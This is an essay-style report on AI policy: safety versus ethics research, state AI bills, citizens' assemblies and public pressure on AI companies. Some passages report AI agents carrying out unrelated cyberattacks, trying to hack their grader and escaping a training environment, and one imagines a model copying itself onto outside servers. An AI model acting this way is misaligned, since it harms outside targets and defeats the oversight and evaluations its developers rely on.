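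People with the second fear should worry about some of the same numbers. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with biological risk, tests for dangerous abilities, models that scheme against their developers, or ways to control such models. Everyday concerns can hardly have displaced this work, since so few safety papers mention them. Most safety researchers were doing technical work on models, such as interpretability (examining what happens inside a model) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Many of them may do this work because they fear loss of control. AI companies also self-publish much of their research on scheming outside conferences, so 28 underestimates the effort.

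Surveillance did no better. Just 27 of the 4,226 ethics papers were mainly about surveillance and policing, though another 949 dealt with privacy.

These totals depend on where the researchers drew the line between safety and ethics. Silva used a deliberately narrow definition of safety and had the models read only titles and abstracts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found a much wider range of motives in safety research and proposed treating the field as part of technological safety in general, partly to attract more money. That might well work, but people with the second fear would expect the new money to go to the easier problems.

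The two fields also rarely work together, which is another reason to doubt that either takes many resources from the other. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 safety and ethics papers and found that 83% of collaborations took place within one community, so a new safety project seldom takes up an ethics researcher's time. The separation isn't complete, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. The fields probably compete most for students who haven't yet chosen a subject, and co-authorship records can't show what those students would otherwise have studied.

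A sudden change in funding would be a good test of whether one concern crowds out the other. Suppose a large donor begins to pay for safety research at ten universities and turns down ten similar ones. If the funded universities then train fewer students in ethics than the others, safety money has displaced ethics research. A large gift for research on present harms would similarly test whether that money displaces safety research.

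### Legislation

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic of AI hype, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument, both for individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other despite their reluctance to cooperate. One of his examples is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as the most dangerous models. But three of the four round tables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which is some evidence for the distraction argument.

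A president can put everything into one executive order, but legislators need a majority and may drop some provisions to save others. A coalition is worth that danger if it raises the chance of getting a law that covers catastrophic risk. That chance is p × s, where p is the chance that an AI law passes and s is the chance that it covers catastrophic risk if it passes.

Suppose safety groups working alone have a 20% chance of passing a law, and that such a law would be 80% likely to cover catastrophic risk. Their chance of getting a law that covers catastrophic risk is then 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. If they join forces with parents' groups, the chance of passing a law rises to 50%, but the chance that it covers catastrophic risk falls to 40% because the new allies care more about chatbots. The overall chance is now 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so the coalition helps. If the chance of coverage fell to 30%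 instead, the overall chance would be 15%, and the safety groups would have done better alone. With these invented numbers, the coalition helps only if the chance of coverage stays above 32%.

The coalition also raises the chance that legislators will pass a law that leaves catastrophic risk out, from 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If they then consider AI dealt with and ignore it for five years, the increase from 0.16 to 0.20 in the chance of a law that covers catastrophic risk isn't worth the delay. If they instead extend the first law to more dangerous systems, as Trippenbach and colleagues hope, the coalition is more valuable than that increase suggests.

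In 2026, legislators in at least four states proposed AI bills that combined protection against catastrophes with protection for children. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* describes the bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah.

What happened in Nebraska came closest to the second fear. The Secure AI Project, an AI safety group, testified for the combined bill, LB 1083, alongside Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. According to the Nebraska Legislature, nobody testified against it and the committee approved it 7–0. But LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows that the legislature postponed the bill indefinitely on 17 April, which ended it.

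On the same day, a chatbot safety act became law in Nebraska as part of a bill about farm data. All 49 senators had voted for that bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Adopt the Agricultural Data Privacy Act*. According to the Nebraska Legislature, the act requires chatbot operators to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and to block sexually explicit content. LB 1083, the combined bill that included provisions on catastrophic risks, did not pass. However, the chatbot act had started as a separate bill rather than as a version of LB 1083 with those provisions removed, and LB 1083 might have failed anyway.

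In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote a combined bill, HB 286, with help from AI experts and child safety groups. His announcement, in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, put support among voters at 90%. President Trump had hinted in his December 2025 executive order that the administration would leave state child safety laws alone, according to Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026). The administration still called HB 286 "unfixable" in a one-line memo, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), and the bill stalled, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

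Dropping catastrophic risk wouldn't necessarily have helped. A separate bill on companion chatbots passed Utah's House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

Tennessee's combined bill passed the House 92 to 1 (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026). StateScoop reported that the White House had reviewed the bill by then, and that an analyst told a state advisory council the review had led to a much narrower bill. BillTrack50 (2026) lists the Senate's version as dead on 24 April.

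Illinois, by contrast, enacted a law aimed at catastrophic harm. The House passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, and the governor signed it on 6 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It applies to developers whose models take more than 10^26 calculations to train, and it places stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028 the largest developers will need independent audits, a requirement advocates had failed to get into the California and New York laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three states' laws concentrate on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

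The three failures don't establish that coalitions backfire, because the states also differ in other ways. Democrats run California, New York and Illinois, while Republicans control Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, where a Republican White House has more influence. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts elsewhere. The failures are evidence that popular allies may raise p less than campaigners hope, since one powerful opponent can cancel out a nearly unanimous vote. They provide almost no information about s, which describes only laws that pass. To estimate s, researchers would have to compare the first and final texts of many combined bills that became law, and find out who asked for each cut.

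Chatbots take up more of legislators' time than catastrophic risk does. State lawmakers introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and at least a dozen became law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Only a handful of bills each year deal with catastrophic risk, so a single success in Illinois does not clearly mean that they succeed less often than chatbot bills, of which about one in eight became law.

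A bipartisan House draft bill published on 4 June seemed to confirm the fears of both sides. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). To people who fear that catastrophic concerns crowd out everyday ones, the draft seemed to give up protection from everyday harm in exchange for protection from catastrophe. But a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

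In the Senate, an everyday concern delayed other AI legislation. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a session for amending and voting on legislation before the August recess to focus on child safety. By September, according to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), he was negotiating with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar over a bill on catastrophic risk. Their draft would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

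## Whether non-specialists can judge a technical risk

The senators who want to let the government block unsafe AI models have never built an AI model themselves. They rely on experts for the facts, as legislators do when they regulate aircraft and medicines. Ordinary people have no staff to brief them, and sceptics of public involvement doubt that they could judge a danger as technical as loss of control.

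Lay people might be unable to understand the argument that humans could lose control of superintelligent AI. They might understand it but change their minds as soon as they discuss it with others. Or they might hold steady, well-informed views that add nothing to what specialists already know. The evidence on each of these problems is different.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a training method will stop a model from deceiving its users is a question of fact, but how much risk is acceptable and who should decide are questions of value. Suppose researchers estimate that a new model has a 1% chance of escaping control and a 30% chance of leading to a cure for a common cancer. A nurse can't check either estimate, but she is as entitled as any researcher to an opinion on whether the possible cure is worth the risk.

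Many practical questions require both a technical estimate and a value judgment. An engineer who calls a model "safe enough to release" has estimated the danger and decided how much of it other people should accept. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes separating these steps by letting the public choose the goals and having experts work out rules to achieve them. That is harder with superintelligence, because experts disagree so much about the danger that choosing which of them to believe may settle the whole question.

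Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, applies the distinction to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and make recommendations. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had helped to set. For example, if a company discovers that its model has copied itself onto outside servers, engineers have to respond that day, but an assembly could have decided a year earlier whether they may shut down a service that hospitals depend on.

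How much people need to know also depends on their role. An audience only has to follow an explanation. People who suggest research topics need to know their own work and lives, as Wynne's sheep farmers did. Allies who ask a senator for a pause should know roughly what a pause would involve, or they may campaign for something they would oppose if they understood it. Decision-makers need to know the most. Voters in a referendum on superintelligence, for example, would have to meet Anderson's standard of being able to judge which experts to trust.

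Americans seem to want public debate about AI policy to address both science and values. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. On average, respondents wanted 57% of future debate to focus on science and 42% on the public's values.

### Whether people can follow the argument

Most people know that current AI systems make mistakes. In the same survey, 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 68% rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. But 42% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and only 33% disagreed. Taken literally, that statement all but rules out loss of control, but some respondents may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a prompt, which is often true.

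A truck driver needs no mathematics to understand why a system that schedules cranes would have a reason to avoid being switched off. It is much harder to tell whether real systems will reason this way, and many AI experts are no better able to judge, since most of those in Field's survey barely knew the concept of instrumental convergence.

An event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 tested how people respond to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares of MIRI presented it for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

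Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the anonymous survey answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. The main question asked respondents to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) didn't change their answer.

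People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Had heard or read about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it. The experts' result is weak evidence because it depends on two people, and all ten rated their own expertise. The trend across the larger groups is clearer.

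This audience was unusual because attendees chose to come to a talk about a book that predicts everyone's death, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about extinction was 5%. That survey didn't ask respondents to assume unimpeded development, which may explain some of the gap.

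Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The study had no control group and no later survey to check whether the changes lasted. People also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new material might have made them feel they had known less.

The bigger problem is that the survey recorded people's beliefs without testing their understanding. Newcomers also became much more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but a good speaker can make people confident without helping them understand. Before the event, people who had read a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to newcomers'. If the argument permanently raised the estimates of everyone who heard it, the well-read should have given higher estimates from the start. Perhaps the well-read had since come across good objections, or perhaps the newcomers who chose to attend were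 already unusually worried.

Researchers could separate understanding from persuasion by randomly assigning people to hear Soares, a sceptic or both. They could then ask everyone to explain the best argument on each side, and survey them again three months later. The Harvard results show that an hour shifted many newcomers' views, but a talk by a sceptic might have shifted them just as far the other way.

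### Whether views hold up after discussion

Deliberative exercises give people more time and a wider range of speakers. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes four days of meetings in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and received 734 completed questionnaires. They then chose 40 people from the 177 respondents who were willing to attend, using a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and politics.

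The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, then chose their own issues. They narrowed eight groups of issues to five and produced 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a task force against cybercrime.

On average, participants reported viewing AI more favourably afterwards. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues similarly found, in an experiment with a control group, that participants who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making were more supportive of it overall. The experiment is summarised on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page.

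At Harvard, by contrast, people became more worried. The results are compatible, because someone who learns that AI helps doctors diagnose disease and that superintelligence might be uncontrollable can reasonably change her mind about both. But they suggest that the outcome depends a lot on what people hear. An organiser could calm citizens by talking about hospitals or alarm them by talking about extinction. A group that hears only alarming examples could even start a small availability cascade.

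Even a careful organiser may have its own interests. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly, helped to fund it and supplied its main expert, Marcel Salathé. In one of their 20 proposals, participants called for long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. They may well have wanted more public research for their own reasons. In the earlier questionnaire, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, while 10% trusted technology companies. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this is only modest reassurance because people can't easily notice what a briefing has left out.

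Stanford University's deliberative polls offer a stronger design. Researchers survey participants, have them discuss balanced material and question experts, then survey them again and compare them with a control group that did not take part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such poll from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They considered the proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The control group helps researchers tell whether the discussion or the news changed people's views, but not whether different briefing materials would have led to a different result. To test that, organisers would have to run the exercise twice with materials from rival experts.

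### What lay people add

A 2023 experiment is the best-documented attempt to find out what lay people know or want that specialists have missed. Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, which at the time used a written list of principles to decide which answers to reinforce. Anthropic's staff had written the list, drawing on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

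For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. A survey company recruited them to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because they had given unusable answers in a trial run. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything off topic or offensive.

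To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. They set the cutoff there so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

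*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than an ordinary majority vote. If the two groups were the same size and everyone in one but only half of the other agreed with a statement, 75% of participants would support it, but it would score 0.5 and fail. The objection still applies to small minorities spread across both groups, because they depend on other people's votes.

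About half of the concepts on the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities. Anthropic's list discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their lists of principles. They performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles, so the bias test is only indirect evidence that the public's list worked as intended.

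Lay people had therefore noticed something useful that the developers had missed, but it was about how a chatbot should treat its users, which ordinary people know from experience. The experiment is not evidence that they would spot a flaw in a plan for controlling superintelligence.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that revealed disagreements about values. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. All had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

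On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Actual support for the Model Spec may be lower than 80%, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. The disagreements are more informative, because how freely a chatbot should discuss sex or politics is a question of values.

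### Who chooses the questions, and what sponsors adopt

Critics of token participation say that sponsors choose the questions and can ignore the answers. In the essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can attract plenty of participation but give people no real influence unless institutions commit to using the results.

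Both companies kept control of the questions. Anthropic's participants could write their own rules, but only for a chatbot's behaviour. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The reason was sensible, but the removal shows how the format excludes some of what people want. OpenAI chose the prompts and prepared the answers, so participants could pick an answer and explain their choice but could not ask whether OpenAI should build a more powerful model.

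Around half of the ideas on the public's list were new, but Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added only one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, the one on disability. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution's list of principles with a long document explaining the values it wants Claude to have. The announcement says Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude, and mentions no public process.

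OpenAI did more, though how much more is harder to judge. It adopted some of the changes its researchers derived from people's answers, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was least likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it acknowledged that an update process with many automated steps might not seem legitimate.

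A sponsor can refuse a popular proposal in good faith. OpenAI's reviewers worried that more permissive rules could enable manipulation on a massive scale. OpenAI had not asked participants, who looked at one prompt at a time, to consider that risk. But this worry depends on a factual prediction, which OpenAI could have presented to participants before asking them again. It would also help if sponsors committed in advance to either adopt any proposal above a certain level of support or publish their reasons for refusing it.

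The Swiss participants had far more freedom to set the agenda, but no institution had promised to act on their proposals, which the organisers offered as a basis for further academic and political discussion. In these three cases, at least, the sponsors with power to act kept tight control of the questions, and participants chose their own issues only where the sponsor lacked the power to carry out most of the results.

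The companies mainly asked the public for suggestions about chatbots. Those suggestions can improve a product, but they don't give anyone outside the company a vote on the risks it takes. If a company cites such an exercise as public consent to its plans, it is claiming agreement to something it didn't ask about.

### Whether anyone has asked about superintelligence

None of these exercises asked lay people to decide whether companies should build superintelligence, or on what conditions. An earlier pilot dealt more directly with AI safety. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that also worked on Anthropic's experiment, asked Americans in an online survey to rank the risks of AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says that the list would inform tests of models and conditions for their release. This promise is weaker evidence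 of public influence than a change to a test would be.

The Swiss assembly touched on loss of control. In a questionnaire beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% for job losses. Participants called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted to limit its autonomous decision-making. Although jobs became one of their five issues, none of their 20 proposals dealt specifically with systems that escape control. People may find it easier to propose a retraining fund than a solution to a problem that experts don't know how to solve.

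*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to help set the pace of the most advanced AI. It compares the race to build such AI to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will go after a hare if he expects the others to leave. AI companies and governments might likewise prefer a shared slowdown if they could trust one another. Independent evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its promises, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the company brought in and who apply the company's definition of danger.

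An assembly could set limits that no single company had written, but it would still need evaluators to establish the facts and could not force anyone to comply. A government that suspects foreign inspectors might also suspect a foreign assembly, especially if it distrusts the people who chose the speakers. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to decide how much risk is acceptable than as a way to make rivals trust each other.

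In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore writes that the best plan would be in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, but that there may not be enough time for it. A national assembly would be much faster, since the Swiss participants needed only two weekends. Experts could estimate the probability of disaster, while the assembly considered what evidence of safety a company must produce before it trains a more powerful system and who should have the authority to refuse permission.

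## Whether public pressure changes policy and research, and at what cost

No citizens' assembly has authority over superintelligence, so people who worry about AI have had to rely on elections, lawsuits, phone calls to senators and complaints to companies. It is hard to tell how much these have achieved, because a senator who votes the way callers asked may have had other reasons, and a company that changes its chatbot after a lawsuit may already have planned the change.

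### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. Leicht gives much of the credit to popular opposition led by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. PauseAI also campaigned against the moratorium, but by his account it contributed very little compared with Bannon's side.

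The vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Two days earlier, Blackburn had agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, on a five-year version of it. She abandoned the deal a day later, after conservatives and child safety groups objected. That left few senators with a reason to defend the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

A five-year moratorium might well have passed without those objections, so this is good evidence that pressure can change AI law. But fear of AI was only one motive, since seventeen Republican governors wanted to protect their states' powers and Blackburn wanted to protect Nashville's musicians from AI imitations. The AI industry was also divided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying he publicly fought the moratorium because it would have blocked state rules without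 creating any federal ones.

Federal efforts to restrict state AI laws continued after the vote. Trump signed an executive order against them that December, and the House draft of June 2026 would have frozen many of them for three years.

### Data centres and the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly every case. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

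Voters made these decisions themselves, so their influence is clearer than in the Senate's case. But the results are weak evidence of public concern about superintelligence, because opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and might have fought an aluminium smelter just as hard. A company that loses in one county can also build in another.

In late September, before the midterms, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, defining it as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it.

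Despite the article's title, the poll doesn't show that superintelligence affected anyone's vote. Voters ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI on the eve of the election. According to the AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so voters who did care about it had no obvious party to support. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI.

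The election may still change AI policy. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Democrats won and that calls for new restrictions on AI development are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts. Someone who voted Democratic because of food prices may have helped elect a legislator who will restrict AI.

### Trump's change of tone

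In September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and in November he said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States behind. His position was already mixed in September, so the November remark was less of a reversal under pressure than it looks. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reports that by 13 September he was already saying guardrails could be added, even as he rejected a slowdown. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) reports that around the same time he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

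On 29 September, five weeks before the election, Trump announced an accord with the leaders of AI companies that included internal and external reviews of the technology. The accord was voluntary, as reflected in the title of Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) covered the November interview. Ten days after that interview, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

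Public opinion may have contributed to the change in tone. Trump's ratings on AI were poor, and the interview came within a week of his party's defeat. But he also had to deal with stronger Democrats in Congress, and he said in the interview that he was willing to work with them on safeguards. Company leaders had also been asking for a slowdown. Any of these could explain his few conciliatory remarks.

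*AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), quotes the investor Michael Burry's view that Trump opposes a slowdown because AI construction is propping up the American economy and Trump cannot let it falter. If Burry is right, pressure from voters who dislike AI competes with pressure from voters who would dislike a recession, and the two groups overlap.

### Children and users in distress

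Companies have made more specific changes to protect children. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A year later the company announced it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It cited news reports and questions from regulators about how such conversations affect teenagers.

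Companies rarely credit outside pressure so openly, and Character.AI had a strong commercial reason to keep its teenage users. Without the lawsuits and the coverage, the change would probably have come much later, if at all. It is harder to say which kind of pressure mattered most. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, so the company may have been reacting more to the threat of a law than to angry parents. But the senators were responding to the parents, some of whom had testified to Congress.

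OpenAI's case is less clear. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. A week later OpenAI announced that it would release parental controls within a month. It said the work was already under way, which is plausible because few companies could design such controls in a week. The lawsuit may have sped up the release without being the reason OpenAI built the controls.

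In both cases, people could point to a particular child, a particular product and a change the company could make within months, but nobody can sue over a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

### The proposals to pace development

In autumn 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on the pace of AI progress, which campaigners had demanded since 2023. According to the companies, public opinion was not the main reason.

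In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

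He also writes that society "must have a say" in how the technology is used, and that a slower pace would give the public more time to deliberate. In this argument, the public benefits from the slowdown but does not cause it.

Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. So he doesn't credit the campaigners who supported one then. But they may have influenced him indirectly, because by the time he decided that AI was moving too fast, people had been debating pauses, and how to verify them, for three years.

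On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes a law requiring risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies.

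OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to continue building smarter AI but want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argue shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

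OpenAI also wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In principle, that gives the public the decision. But according to Constantin, the proposal doesn't specify what the first limit would be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. It also includes no procedure for society to make this decision.

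The companies' explanations aren't conclusive. A chief executive who fears a stricter law may propose a milder one and give purely technical reasons for it. Both proposals came out within a month of an election that strengthened the case for regulation, and Anthropic had become a publicly traded company less than two weeks earlier, so it had new shareholders to reassure. But Amodei made his first proposal in September, before anyone knew the election result, and OpenAI's pause that month was a direct response to the escape.

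Pressure from employees is better documented. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to pace development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Amodei writes that hiring can also spread safety practices. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He adds that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a safety practice mainly to please Anthropic, so its rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

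Campaigners may not see any of this as a success. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

### What researchers study

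There is much less evidence that public concern changes what researchers study. The best-documented case is emotional dependence on chatbots, and researchers became interested in it before most of the public did. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued Character.AI, OpenAI discussed users' emotional reliance on its models in a safety report and said it intended to study the problem. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used the chatbot most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it.

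The Raine lawsuit came that August. In October, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies such as psychosis to the standard safety tests for future models. Specialists had chosen to study emotional reliance themselves, but public pressure probably helped turn it from a research question into a routine test. This may matter more to users than another paper would, because a company can delay a release based on a test result.

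Research on a subject the public worries about is not necessarily a response to that worry. Jobs are the public's top fear in several surveys, and Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's main risks and links to economic scenarios from Anthropic's own institute. But economists have studied automation for decades, and AI companies need to know how their products affect work.

Work on surveillance suggests that public pressure has limited influence. Surveillance is one of the public's more common fears, yet hardly any of the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro classified were mainly about it. Barak's proposal to test models for their use in mass surveillance came out of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which he had a professional stake. Research on the concentration of power also has origins other than public pressure. The research organisation Forethought based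 its 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power on the argument that rulers with AI would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, which does not depend on opinion polls.

Transformer suggests two reasons why lay concerns have had little effect. The field often ranks worries about jobs and income below alignment and interpretability, and few of its technical roles are held by women, who worry more about AI. Akshyae Singh, who trains video makers, adds that people in the field rarely try anything without concrete proof that it will work. If he is right, the field will wait for evidence that including the public helps, but there will be little evidence until somebody tries it.

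Funders could make it easier to trace what influences them by publishing their reasons for each call for proposals. If a foundation wrote that it was funding work on surveillance because people kept naming it in surveys, that would be better evidence of public influence than any comparison of dates.

### Whether AI has become partisan

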